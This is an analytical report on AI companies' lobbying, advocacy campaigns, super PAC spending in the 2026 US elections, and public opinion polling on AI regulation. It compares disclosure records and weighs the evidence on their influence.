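The figures in the 2026 column come from Issue One. The 2025 figures for Alphabet and Microsoft are also Issue One's, as reported by Raw Story. Those for Meta and Nvidia come from *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*, and Anthropic's comes from Quartz (2026). OpenAI's 2025 figure is the sum of its for-profit company's four quarterly reports. It leaves out the nonprofit parent, which filed separately and spent $150,000 in the second quarter, according to Axios (2025).

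Anthropic spent more on lobbying in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. Meta spent slightly less in the second quarter than its 2025 quarterly average. The six companies together paid for 324 lobbyists that quarter, up from the 307 that Fortune (2026) counted for the first quarter.

Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026) reports that Meta again spent more on lobbying than any other large technology company in the third quarter of 2026, at $5.9 million. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million, 23 percent more than in the second quarter and 61 percent more than a year earlier.

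The $7.5 million isn't comparable with the figures in the table. Growth of 23 percent implies that the three companies spent about $6.1 million in the second quarter, but the table shows $4.4 million. POGO, a government watchdog, probably added the fees that outside firms reported. LegiList's *Federal Lobbying Disclosure Data* explains that a company's own total should already include those fees, so adding them can count the same money twice. Totals for the same year also vary with the method. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* puts Alphabet's 2025 total at $13.1 million, about a fifth below Issue One's figure.

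These sums are a small part of federal lobbying. The six companies' spending was about 1.2 percent of the $5.33 billion that LegiList gives as the total reported for 2025. Much of their money also went to issues unrelated to AI safety. Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025) notes that Meta, Google and Microsoft also lobby on content moderation, digital taxes, trade, privacy and online safety. Anthropic and OpenAI sell little except AI, so their totals are a closer measure of AI lobbying, but they too cover subjects from copyright to health care.

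Total lobbying spending is a poor measure of influence, as the fight over the moratorium on state AI laws shows. In June 2025 the Financial Times reported that lobbyists acting for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were urging the Senate to pass it. Anthropic publicly opposed it and spent $910,000 on lobbying that quarter, and its disclosure listed the AI provisions of the bill that contained the moratorium. Meta spent several times as much as Anthropic, yet the Senate voted almost unanimously to drop the moratorium. Governors and state attorneys general also fought it, so the vote doesn't show that Anthropic's lobbying worked. The larger companies' lobbying may still have helped the moratorium get as far as the Senate floor.

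### Records in Brussels and Sacramento

The European Union keeps a transparency register in which organizations estimate their annual lobbying costs, often as a range, and list the laws they hope to influence. In October 2025 two groups that campaign against corporate influence, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, added up the entries of 733 technology companies and associations. The total was about €151 million a year, up from €113 million in 2023. Meta was the largest spender, at about €10 million.

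The €151 million covers a whole industry, so it isn't comparable with the six companies' American spending. A fairer comparison is Meta's own reported spending, which is more than twice as high in Washington as in Brussels. A yearly estimate is too coarse to compare with the timing of a particular vote. But the European Commission also publishes the date and subject of meetings that commissioners and their senior staff hold with lobbyists, while American filers name only the chamber or department they lobbied.

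California requires companies that employ lobbyists in Sacramento to file quarterly reports listing their lobbying payments and the bills and agencies they lobbied. As in federal reports, companies don't have to state their position on a bill, but committee staff often list its registered supporters and opponents in their published analyses. A company's position is therefore easier to find for a California bill than for a federal one, unless the company opposed the bill only through its trade association. The state's campaign records can also identify sponsors. In a January 2026 filing, OpenAI listed a campaign committee, the Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition, whose official name includes the words "sponsored by OpenAI."

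### Influence that lobbying reports leave out

Federal lobbying reports have no field for the arguments lobbyists used, so they can't show whether Meta's lobbyists defended open models by talking about China, start-ups or security. The reports also don't cover advertising, election spending or most grants to think tanks. Meta, then called Facebook, funded the American Edge Project, a nonprofit that invoked China in advertising against stricter technology rules.

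Money that supports stronger regulation can also be absent from lobbying disclosures. Politico reported in 2023 that Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, was funding fellows who worked on AI policy in congressional offices. The Horizon Institute, which placed the fellows, said it did not direct their policy work. Fellowships and think tank papers are not legally lobbying, though both can shape elite opinion.

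Some of the best access to government does not require a lobbyist. Issue One notes that Zuckerberg, Nvidia's Jensen Huang, Oracle's Larry Ellison and Andreessen all sit on a White House advisory council on AI. Public Citizen gives the less conspicuous example of data-center companies taking part in the federal energy regulator's proceedings, work that does not appear in lobbying data.

### Public and private positions

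The best-documented gap between a developer's public and private positions concerns the EU's AI Act. In May 2023, OpenAI CEO Sam Altman told the US Senate that government should license the most powerful models. The next month, TIME's *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* described a paper that OpenAI had sent to European officials in September 2022. In the paper, OpenAI argued against treating general-purpose systems as high-risk, a category that carries strict obligations, and wrote, "By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system."

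OpenAI told TIME that policymakers had asked for its views, that the draft law had changed substantially since then, and that it supported the EU's goal of safe AI. The point about timing is reasonable, because the paper predates ChatGPT and came eight months before Altman's testimony. The two positions could also be consistent, since licenses for future models are compatible with light rules for GPT-3. But Altman's general call for regulation received far more attention than the company's specific request for less regulation.

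Microsoft's public and private positions came from different people. In June 2025 its chief scientist, Eric Horvitz, publicly warned that a lack of regulation would "hold us back," according to the Guardian. That month, the Financial Times reported that lobbyists were pushing for the moratorium on Microsoft's behalf. Horvitz was speaking as a scientist, and a large company can employ people who disagree. A lawmaker who heard only Horvitz or only the lobbyists would have misunderstood what Microsoft wanted.

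Issue One alleges a sharper contradiction at Meta. The company has publicly backed federal rules on children's online safety, including age checks by app stores, but allegedly worked privately to add legal immunity for the industry to a Senate bill on that subject. The allegation comes from a campaign group and is weaker evidence than the document that TIME obtained.

In other cases, a company supports regulation in general but objects to a specific bill. Anthropic had called for safety regulation, but in July 2024 it wrote to California legislators asking for changes to SB 1047, including the removal of the state's power to act before any harm occurred. It repeated Amodei's point that the science was immature and argued that liability for disasters would deter carelessness. OpenAI opposed the same bill in a letter a month later, arguing that frontier safety was a matter for the federal government.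 Both letters were public, but a voter who had heard only that the companies favored regulation would have expected more support for the bill.

A company's public and private positions can also match. In March 2025, OpenAI publicly asked for voluntary federal testing. The Revolving Door Project, a group critical of corporate influence, reports that OpenAI then worked with the White House on the voluntary review in the June 2026 order.

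Journalists look for contradictions, so the known cases can't show how common contradictions are. The cases also come disproportionately from places with open records. TIME got OpenAI's paper through a freedom of information request to the European Commission, but reporters cannot do the same with Congress, which exempted itself from the federal Freedom of Information Act.

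## Advertising, paid influencers and the 2026 elections

Lobbying reports don't include what AI companies and their backers spend on persuading the public. They spend some of this money on issue advertising, which promotes a policy, and some on election advertising, which promotes or attacks candidates. Super PACs must tell the Federal Election Commission (FEC) which candidate each purchase supports or opposes, and they report large purchases within a day or two. Nonprofits that run issue advertising disclose far less.

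### Issue campaigns

Meta's American Edge Project started in 2019 and made the race argument years before Congress took up AI safety. In 2022 the Washington Post described how the group fought antitrust bills by placing opinion articles in regional newspapers, commissioning studies and working with business associations and former national security officials. Its argument closely resembled the answer on breakups in Zuckerberg's 2018 notes.

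A newer group, Build American AI, applied the argument to AI. It is the dark-money arm of Leading the Future, the largest pro-industry super PAC network. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) described the group's purpose as running issue ads for federal rules in place of state ones.

Taylor Lorenz (2026), in WIRED's *A Dark-Money Campaign Is Paying Influencers to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat*, reported that Build American AI was behind a series of sponsored social media videos. The price was about $5,000 a video. Viewers could easily mistake the videos for the creators' own opinions. Few other paid campaigns used the AI race with China as an argument so directly. The videos' effect on opinion is unknown, because nobody appears to have compared people who saw them with similar people who didn't.

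Some of the messaging was covert. In June 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, linked several fake social media accounts to Build American AI. One of them, @JonathanDoomer, posed as an AI critic and posted pro-China opinions and memes promoting violence to stop AI. Build American AI did not deny the link but said the accounts were not a "core part" of its strategy. In April the outlet Model Republic had linked Leading the Future to The Wire by Acutus, an automated news site that allegedly sent AI agents posing as journalists to interview people.

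In its campaign on child safety, by contrast, OpenAI asked for regulation. In October 2025 California's governor vetoed a bill on children's use of chatbots. Common Sense Media, the children's advocacy group behind the bill, proposed a ballot measure to replace it, and OpenAI answered with a competing measure. The two agreed on a joint version in January 2026. Other advocacy groups objected that it would shield AI companies from liability and weaken age checks. The two then dropped the ballot measure and formed the Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition to negotiate with the legislature. OpenAI pledged $10 million to the coalition.

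In April the San Francisco Standard reported that child-safety groups had received requests to endorse the coalition's priorities and had not realized how deeply OpenAI was involved. At least two groups withdrew after they found out. State filings name OpenAI as the sponsor, but people who receive such requests seldom look them up. The newspaper called the priorities vague and fairly uncontroversial, so the complaint was mainly about OpenAI's involvement.

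### Two networks of super PACs

Leading the Future launched in August 2025, after talks between Andreessen Horowitz's head of government affairs and OpenAI's Chris Lehane. Andreessen and Horowitz each gave $25 million, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, jointly gave another $25 million, according to *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026). The Brockmans' donation did not come from OpenAI, but Greg Brockman has described his political spending as serving the company's mission, and journalists often call the network "OpenAI-linked".

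The Leading the Future network copied Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that spent heavily in 2024. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes Fairshake's method as building up a huge fund, punishing candidates who favored rules it opposed, and giving money to allies in both parties. Leading the Future has one arm for Democrats, Think Big, and one for Republicans, American Mission. It wants a single federal law on AI that would preempt state laws.

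By February, the network had announced more than $125 million, according to Axios' *The AI influence network's power players* (2026), but by July its three super PACs had reported raising $75.8 million, according to Citation Needed's *Networks*, part of a tracker run by the technology writer Molly White. An announced total can include pledges, and the super PACs' reports don't include money given to the nonprofit.

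Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, founded Public First to counter Leading the Future. Public First also has an arm for each party, Jobs and Democracy PAC and Defending Our Values, and an affiliated nonprofit, Public First Action. The group wants states to keep their authority over AI, whistleblowers to have legal protection, and developers of advanced models to be required to make disclosures.

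Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action in February 2026, saying that it did not want to "sit on the sidelines" (WYSU 2026). Reuters reported a $20 million donation in July, apparently a second gift. Anthropic stipulated that the money could not be spent on elections. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million of his own money to the super PAC network.

The restriction matters less than it seems, because a nonprofit with $20 million for public education can spend more of its other money on elections. The sources of that other money are mostly unknown. *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* lists $30 million from undisclosed sources, and Carson has said that employees of OpenAI, Google and other companies gave to the group. Anthropic disclosed its gift voluntarily. Still, voters who saw a Jobs and Democracy PAC advertisement could not trace its funding,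 and neither could viewers of Build American AI's videos.

The two networks' policies are closer than their fight suggests. Both accept some guardrails and want to protect children online, according to a CNBC article that Rep. Ted Lieu's office republished. They disagree mainly about preemption.

Meta set up its own committees for state elections, including Forge the Future in Texas and Making Our Tomorrow in Illinois. Two others, with $45 million and $20 million, were dormant when *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* listed them. The Texas Tribune (2026) found that a Meta-backed PAC spent more than $1.2 million on Texas primaries for state offices. The sums are modest, but most American AI law comes from state legislatures.

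### How few advertisements mentioned AI

In the year's first primaries, in Texas and North Carolina, NBC News found no reference to AI in either network's advertisements. In Texas, American Mission promoted the Republican Chris Gober as a "MAGA warrior" and came closest to mentioning AI when it cited his support for technology investment to "defeat China". It also advertised for another Republican, Jessica Steinmann, promising that she would advance American innovation, support the police and make life more affordable. The Texas Tribune linked the omission of AI to polls showing that most voters were skeptical of it.

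Just before the election, *Three questions that will define AI's political power* (Curi, 2026) reported that Public First's super PACs, like the other network, had largely avoided AI in their television and online ads. Candidates' positions on AI also did not always match those of the network backing them. Public First's Defending Our Values supported Alex Mealer, a Texas Republican who told the Texas Tribune that she wanted uniform national rules and American dominance over China. She also hoped to write President Trump's AI framework into law. That framework asks Congress to override state laws, a step Public First opposes.

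No one seems to have published the percentage of advertisements that mentioned AI. It cannot be calculated from FEC records, because super PACs describe their purchases in phrases such as "Media placement" and "Digital ad buy", which don't indicate what the advertisements say. The Tech Oversight Project, a group that campaigns against large technology companies, collects the advertisements themselves in *Elections 2026* (2026), but acknowledges that it cannot catalog every digital one.

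These omissions limit what the elections can show. An advertisement that praises a candidate's record on policing can test whether money wins votes, but not whether voters accept the argument that regulation would give China the lead, because the advertisement doesn't make that argument. Democratization and open-source release appear even less often in accounts of the campaign advertising.

Some groups that wanted stricter rules did talk about AI. Guardrails Alliance attacked Republicans and Democrats for their positions on it in Arizona, Montana, North Carolina and California. A Democratic group, Tomorrow Together, attacked Republicans over AI in Michigan, Wisconsin, Arizona and Pennsylvania. By Gage's count, all eleven candidates they targeted lost. Tomorrow Together's six wins came against Republicans in a good year for Democrats, so they are weak evidence that the attacks worked. A Democratic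 swing cannot explain the defeats of the Democrats that Guardrails Alliance targeted, but the group may have picked candidates who were already likely to lose.

### Why the totals differ

Published totals differ by tens of millions of dollars, mostly because they stop on different dates and cover different groups. Three of the five totals below stop before the election. *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026) used third-quarter filings. *Tracking Big Tech's AI Super PACs* (Tech Oversight Project, 2026) added tax records, which can include committees active in state elections.

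| Amount spent | Given by | Groups and dates covered | Records |
|---|---|---|---|
| $79 million | Tech Influence Watch, cited by Stan | AI super PACs in 68 House and Senate seats, full election cycle | FEC spending reports |
| $72.3 million | Transformer's tracker, cited by Gage | AI-focused super PACs, to November 6 | FEC spending reports |
| $59.2 million | Sledge and The Intercept | Leading the Future and Public First only, to October 26 | FEC records |
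| About $50 million | Rouhandeh | Pro-AI and AI-skeptic groups, before the election | Third-quarter FEC filings |
| $54 million | Tech Oversight Project | 17 committees, to June 12 | FEC and tax records |

The $59.2 million is the sum of $50.7 million for primaries and the $8.5 million for the general election given in The Intercept's *How AIPAC and AI Spent Their Money This Midterm Election* (2026). Adding spending by Guardrails Alliance, Tomorrow Together and smaller groups, as well as spending in the last week of the campaign, could plausibly raise the total to between $72 million and $79 million. The remaining gap is probably due to differences in which committees are counted as AI groups.

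Duplicate entries are another possible cause. Citation Needed's *Recent expenditures* lists four purchases of $294,142 each by Jobs and Democracy PAC on one day in June. They may be four separate purchases, or the PAC may have reported the same purchase more than once.

The sources also disagree about which side spent more. Gage reports that industry-aligned groups spent $27.9 million and their opponents $44.4 million. Sledge reports about $34.8 million for Leading the Future and about $24.4 million for Public First. Gage's larger figure for the opponents makes sense because it includes groups outside Public First. But Gage's industry figure is about $7 million lower than Sledge's for Leading the Future alone, even though Sledge stopped counting earlier. The two probably counted spending differently. Both sides appear to have spent tens of millions of dollars, but it is unclear which spent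 more.

Headlines about hundreds of millions of dollars refer to fundraising. The Tech Oversight Project counted $237 million raised by June, more than four times what the groups had spent. All the post-election figures predate December 3, when the super PACs' final campaign reports were due.

### The New York primary

The networks spent the most on a Democratic House primary in Manhattan. Leading the Future's priority was to defeat Alex Bores, a state assembly member who had co-written New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act. Bores finished second in June to Micah Lasher, another assembly member.

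Estimates of the spending depend on which groups are included, but all three counts show much more AI money for Bores than against him. Sledge puts the two networks' total at $21.3 million, of which about $8.2 million came from Leading the Future against Bores and $13.2 million from Public First for him. Stan puts Public First's share at about $15 million. Citation Needed's *Top races influenced by crypto and AI industry super PAC money* includes every group it tracks and counts $19.2 million for Bores and $8.2 million against him.

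Leading the Future's advertisements gave voters other reasons to reject Bores. One attacked him for his former job at Palantir, a data company that works with Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). Wright's *How allies of AI are ramping up their political donations* quotes the narrator as saying, "ICE is powered by Bores' tech." Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of Palantir, was among Leading the Future's backers. The network evidently thought Manhattan Democrats would respond more to an attack over immigration enforcement than to a warning about red tape or China.

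A tracker that records whether a PAC achieved its goal would count the race as a win for the AI industry because the candidate the PAC opposed lost, but the industry gained much less in policy terms because the winner, Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. If both leading candidates support safety rules, the result cannot show that voters rejected such rules. Lasher was also a former aide to the district's retiring congressman, Jerrold Nadler, and could have won without the industry's help.

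Public First's supporters have a similar problem, because their side spent more, on a candidate with an unusually strong record on AI, and lost. Even if the result discredits the industry's message because Lasher favored regulation, it also shows that writing a safety law was not enough to win a seat. According to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), Bores later said that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI". That is plausible, but a candidate who has just lost has good reason to look for some benefit in the campaign.

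### The general election

Both networks spent less after the primaries. By October 26 they had put $8.5 million into the general election, about a seventh of their total. Only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, according to Sledge, who used independent race ratings to identify them. Leading the Future eventually spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly on safe seats, as Stan reports from WIRED.

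A group can report a high success rate by backing candidates who are certain to win. If it backs 20 of them and two candidates in close races, and loses both close races, it can advertise a success rate of 91 percent. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found this pattern among crypto and AI super PACs. Their candidates won all the safe races, but most of the money they spent on competitive races backed losers.

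The AI industry spent more on South Carolina's Senate race than on any other competitive general-election race, but the candidate it backed lost. Darline Graham had entered the Senate in July to fill the seat of her late brother, Lindsey Graham. Two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting her. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and built a website under that name. Another group, Government That Works PAC, ran an advertisement claiming that data centers were "bankrolling her campaign, so they get no regulations". Andrews won in a state that Trump had carried by about 18 points in 2024.

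The South Carolina spending is hard to reconcile with Sledge's count. Five percent of $59.2 million is about $3 million, less than the $4.5 million that Rouhandeh reported for Graham alone. Sledge may have counted the seat as safe, or much of the spending may have come after the October 26 cutoff. Either way, competitive general-election races received a small share, about 6 percent ($4.8 million of $79 million).

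In this race, the industry's money became an argument against its candidate, which fits the view that its support was harmful. But Graham had been in office for less than four months, and Andrews also campaigned on living costs, health care and ending the war with Iran. An October poll showed the race tied at 48 percent each. Groups often rush money to allies who are already in danger of losing, so heavy spending on a losing candidate may not have caused the loss.

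The national swing toward Democrats is an even larger complication. Besides South Carolina, Democrats took Republican Senate seats in Iowa, Texas, Maine, North Carolina, Ohio and Kansas, according to Walker (2026), in *Democrat Annie Andrews Will Take Over Lindsey Graham’s South Carolina Senate Seat*. Trump had carried Kansas by about 16 points, so a Republican could lose a safe state that year without a nickname like "Data Center Darline". In Fortune's tally of the closest races, which Stan cites, most Republicans backed by either AI network lost. Public First called the results a "crushing blow" to the industry's efforts against regulation, but the Republicans it backed also did badly. If opposition to AI regulation had been decisive, they should have done better than the Republicans backed by Leading the Future.

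AI groups were vulnerable to the swing because of the candidates they funded. Citation Needed reports that by early November they had spent $35.7 million supporting Democrats and $25.5 million supporting Republicans. Without the $19.2 million for Bores, the Democratic total is $16.5 million.

In 2024, a good year for Republicans, Fairshake spent about $40 million against the Ohio Democrat Sherrod Brown, who lost his Senate race. In 2026 Brown ran for Ohio's other Senate seat, crypto and AI groups spent $24 million against him, and he won. The candidate was the same and the method was similar, so the political climate is a likelier explanation for the different result than a sudden change in how well advertising works.

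Voters decided more directly on data centers. By Gage's count, 40 of 41 local ballot measures on them, in ten states, went against the industry. Ballot measures have no party label, so the partisan swing is a weaker explanation for these results, which are good evidence that the public disliked the industry's building projects. But the measures were probably held where opposition was already organized, and they concerned land, water and electricity. A voter can reject a nearby data center and still believe that the United States must beat China, or that developers should not need a license.

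### Did the spending deter lawmakers?

Despite these losses, fear of more spending may have influenced Congress. White told NPR in June that a major purpose of the Bores campaign was to send a message to other candidates who might support stricter rules, according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026). Ian Vandewalker of the Brennan Center for Justice, a research institute at New York University, told the Texas Tribune that policymakers would probably at least listen to an industry that spends this much, and might be afraid to anger it.

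The threat is most serious in primaries. Most members of Congress hold safe seats, so their main risk is a challenger from their own party. The two networks put about 86 percent of their money into primaries, and Axios' *OpenAI-linked PAC doubles down in Kentucky* (2026) reported that Leading the Future had done better in Republican primaries than in Democratic ones. That record could reasonably have made a Republican hesitate to cosponsor a safety bill. But Public First was also spending in primaries, so a member who supported safety rules could expect some protection.

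Most lawmakers whose behavior is visible moved the other way. Jon Husted, the Ohio Republican whom Brown defeated, had welcomed data centers as lieutenant governor. Crypto and AI groups spent $40 million supporting him in 2026, yet he sponsored a bill to stop data centers from passing the cost of grid upgrades on to households. According to The Intercept, general-election candidates competed to appear the stronger supporter of AI regulation. Stan reports that Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. After the vote, Van Hollen made mandatory evaluations part of his campaign to lead Senate Democrats, which suggests that his colleagues were not terrified of Leading the Future.

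The industry may gain more from electing allies to Congress than from frightening opponents. Brian Roberts, a political scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, described the strategy to the Texas Tribune as electing "kindred spirits" who already agree. Sledge, discussing safe seats, said that a few members who can stop a bill may be as useful as members who can pass one. Most bills need 60 votes to advance in the Senate, so a minority can stop them even after losing control of the chamber. Seeking allies would also explain why Leading the Future spent money on races it could hardly lose. The network still had just over $20 million after the election, enough to threaten an opponent in 2028.

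Election results can't settle whether deterrence worked, because they don't show which bills members decided not to write. Better evidence would come from comparing members the networks threatened with similar members they left alone, to see whether the threatened ones were more likely to withdraw as sponsors of safety bills or soften their demands after June. Nobody appears to have made this comparison yet.

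## Opinion polls and the effect of question wording

Election results depend on many issues besides AI, and most of the 2026 advertising didn't mention AI. Pollsters can ask about AI directly, so polls are better evidence of whether the public has accepted the companies' arguments. But the answers depend partly on how the question is worded. A difference between two years can be read as a trend only if the pollster used the same wording both times, because a change in wording may explain the difference.

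### Concern, trust and support for rules since 2018

*Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang and Dafoe, 2019) reports a survey of 2,000 American adults from June 2018, before ChatGPT, in which 82 percent agreed that AI or robots need careful management. In a 2017 European Union survey with nearly the same question, 88 percent agreed. The polls that organizations have since repeated use other questions, so the 2018 result is a rough baseline that can't be combined with them into a single trend.

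Since December 2022, Pew Research Center (2026), a nonpartisan polling organization, has asked whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes people more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. Pew asked a similar question in 2021 but defined AI first, so that result does not belong in the series. Another Pew report, *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), repeated questions from 2024 about confidence in companies and in government.

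Gallup asks each year about AI's harms and about trust in businesses that use it. Its *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) gives the recent results, and its *Trust in Businesses' Use of AI Improves Slightly* (2025) gives the first trust figure. Two shorter series cover regulation, one from Quinnipiac's university poll (2026) and the other from the progressive polling group Navigator Research (*More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

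| Answer | Earlier results | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI (Pew Research Center) | 38% (2022), 52% (2023), 51% (2024), 50% (2025) | 52% (June) |
| AI does more harm than good (Gallup) | 40% (2023), 31% (2025) | 39% |
| Trust businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly (Gallup) | 21% (2023), 31% (2025) | 27% |
| Little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly (Gottfried and colleagues) | 59% (2024) | 59% (February) |
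| Government is not doing enough to regulate AI (Quinnipiac) | 69% (April 2025) | 74% (March) |
| Want more regulation of AI (Navigator Research) | 60% (December 2025) | 66% (October) |

The largest rise in concern in Pew's series, 14 points, came between December 2022 and August 2023, just after ChatGPT came out. During those months Altman told the Senate that government should license powerful models, and Andreessen published his essay dismissing most fears of AI as panic. Leading the Future was founded two years later.

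Pew's figure then barely moved while Zuckerberg made his case for open source in July 2024, OpenAI sent the White House its requests about China in March 2025, and Leading the Future launched in August 2025. The two-point rise between June 2025 and June 2026 is probably too small to mean anything. Pew gives a margin of error of 1.8 points for its 2026 poll, and if the 2025 poll was equally precise, the margin for the difference is about 2.5 points (√(1.8² + 1.8²)).

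Other polls turned against the industry during its most expensive campaign. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the share of respondents who told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44 to 55 percent, and the share expecting fewer jobs rose from 56 to 70 percent. Gallup's harm figure fell until 2025, then rose almost to its earlier level. Gallup's trust question is about businesses in general, so respondents may have been thinking of a bank's chatbot rather than OpenAI.

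The overall level of concern can also stay steady while groups move in opposite directions. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that the share of adults under 30 who were mainly concerned about AI rose from 42 percent in 2023 to 55 percent in 2026, while the share among people aged 50 to 64 fell from 59 to 47 percent.

Democrats and Republicans also moved in opposite directions. Gottfried and colleagues found that the share of Democrats with little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively rose from 54 percent in 2024 to 74 percent in 2026, while among Republicans it fell from 70 to 61 percent. Trump had replaced Biden by then, so many people were probably judging the president and not the regulators. Distrust of companies rose six points among Democrats and fell seven among Republicans, which is why overall distrust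 stayed at 59 percent. Republicans may have warmed to the companies because they heard the race argument from politicians they trust, or because the companies' leaders had grown close to Trump.

These polls cannot show whether the industry's messaging worked, because nobody can observe what support for more regulation would have been without it. If support would otherwise have reached 70 percent by October 2026, Navigator's 66 percent would mean that the campaign held it down by four points. If support would have reached only 63 percent, the campaign backfired and raised support by three points. Randomized experiments can supply the missing comparison, though on a smaller scale.

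Much else changed in the same period. Voters fought over data centers, Anthropic withheld a model because of its hacking ability, and Public First ran its own campaign for stronger rules. Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, also reports that Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor, thinks AI executives' public warnings about job losses and other risks had reinforced anxieties about AI. Still, the trends are hard to reconcile with the simplest account of influence, in which developers persuade the public and lawmakers follow. Any persuasion was too weak to stop majorities from wanting more rules.

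### Where AI ranks among voters' priorities

In exit polls from the November 2026 election, more than half of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote. Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, seemed to contradict this when he said at a Newsweek event that AI was "literally the bottom option at one percent of what drove their vote," according to Mills.

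Both can be right, because a voter who rates issues one at a time can call AI and several others major factors, but will usually name something other than AI when asked for the main one. In PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), about four in ten voters chose the economy as the country's most important issue and about three in ten chose the state of democracy, leaving only about three in ten for all other answers.

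Polls that ask people to name the most important issue probably understate how much AI matters to them, because someone afraid of losing a job to AI may answer "the economy". Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, told the same Newsweek event that voters felt the world was changing faster and slipping out of their control, and were not angry about any specific thing AI had done. Questions about a single issue probably overstate its importance, because they remind people of a subject they might not have raised.

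Cygnal's respondents still wanted action, naming AI companies and data centers alongside health insurers and drug companies when asked which industries Democrats should crack down on. So opinion heavily favors regulating AI, but the issue decides few votes. Culpepper's account of quiet politics implies that companies would keep much of their influence under these conditions, since a legislator can safely disappoint two-thirds of voters on an issue that determines the votes of one in a hundred. Ignoring voters on data centers is riskier. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that large majorities of voters opposed building them in their own communities.

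### Preferences in seven countries

If American campaigns had made Americans unusually tolerant of light regulation, people elsewhere should care more about safety than Americans do. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) reports a December 2025 survey of 14,239 people, with at least 2,000 each in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States.

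One study used a conjoint experiment, in which people repeatedly choose between two invented proposals whose features vary at random. Each proposal aimed at innovation or safety, gave authority to government or technology companies, and operated nationally or internationally. Because the features varied independently, the researchers could estimate how much each one affected the choice. People never have to say outright that they prefer safety, so this method makes it harder to give the socially respectable answer.

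Across all seven countries, people were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if it aimed at safety (roughly 56 percent against 44). The other two features mattered about a quarter as much. The preference for safety was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States and weaker in Brazil, South Africa and India. In China it was too small to distinguish from chance. Americans had no clear preference between national and international rules, while the Chinese preferred national ones.

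Americans were therefore among the people who cared most about safety, despite hearing the race argument for years. They might have cared even more without it. With a gap of 12 points, many people still chose the proposal aimed at innovation. The proposals concerned AI in workplaces, policing and warfare, not tests for developers of advanced models.

Wealthy, educated people in managerial or professional jobs preferred safety less strongly than others did. Few of them are lawmakers or advisers, but they are the kind of people lawmakers meet.

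### Leadership over China, or safety rules?

Polls that ask only whether American leadership in AI matters produce answers that support the race argument. In spring 2025, 2,000 Americans rated the importance of their country leading the world in developing and using AI, from 0 ("unimportant") to 10 ("critical to U.S. national interest"). *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), from the policy research institute RAND, reports that 37 percent gave it a 10 and 72 percent gave it at least a 6. Respondents gave almost identical ratings when asked how concerned they would be if China became the leader. RAND called the result a "resounding yes" to the idea that AI is a contest the country must win.

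Pew got a more muted answer in June 2026 when it asked 3,488 adults how important it was for the United States to be "the world's leader in developing artificial intelligence". In Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), 43 percent said extremely or very important, 34 percent said somewhat and 22 percent said not too or not at all. The scales differ, so the lower figure may not mean that enthusiasm has fallen since RAND's survey. Counting "somewhat" as important would raise Pew's figure to 77 percent. Pew Research Center's *Topline questionnaire* (2026) gives 22 percent for "extremely important", compared with 37 percent for the top score in RAND's survey.

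Pew found that U.S. leadership in AI was extremely or very important to 54 percent of Republicans and 34 percent of Democrats, and to 56 percent of people over 64 but 26 percent of those under 30. Only 12 percent thought the United States was ahead of China, while 36 percent thought China was ahead and a third were not sure. Companies usually warn that regulation would make the country lose its lead, but most Americans don't believe it has a clear one.

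Neither RAND nor Pew asked people what they would give up for leadership. Three other pollsters did, using trade-off questions that make people choose between two goods, and they found more support for safety.

- The AI Policy Institute (AIPI), a nonprofit that campaigns for more cautious AI development, interviewed 1,040 Americans in June 2024. TIME reported that 75 percent of both Democrats and Republicans preferred "taking a careful controlled approach" to "moving forward on AI as fast as possible" to get extremely powerful AI first. In another question, 50 percent wanted the United States to use its advantage to stop any country from building a powerful system, through safety restrictions and testing. Only 23 percent wanted it to build such a system as fast as possible to beat China.
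- Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, which former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt founded, asked whether government should keep its safety and data security rules at the cost of slower AI development. Vigers and Lall, in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, report that 80 percent said yes and 9 percent chose speed.
- Change Research, a polling firm, asked 2,299 registered voters in March 2025 whether they wanted stricter rules even if American companies became less competitive globally. A majority did.
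- In April 2026 Change Research asked 2,702 voters about stricter rules that might hand China the lead. Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, reports a majority for the rules, though without giving its size or the full question. More Republicans favored regulation than opposed it.

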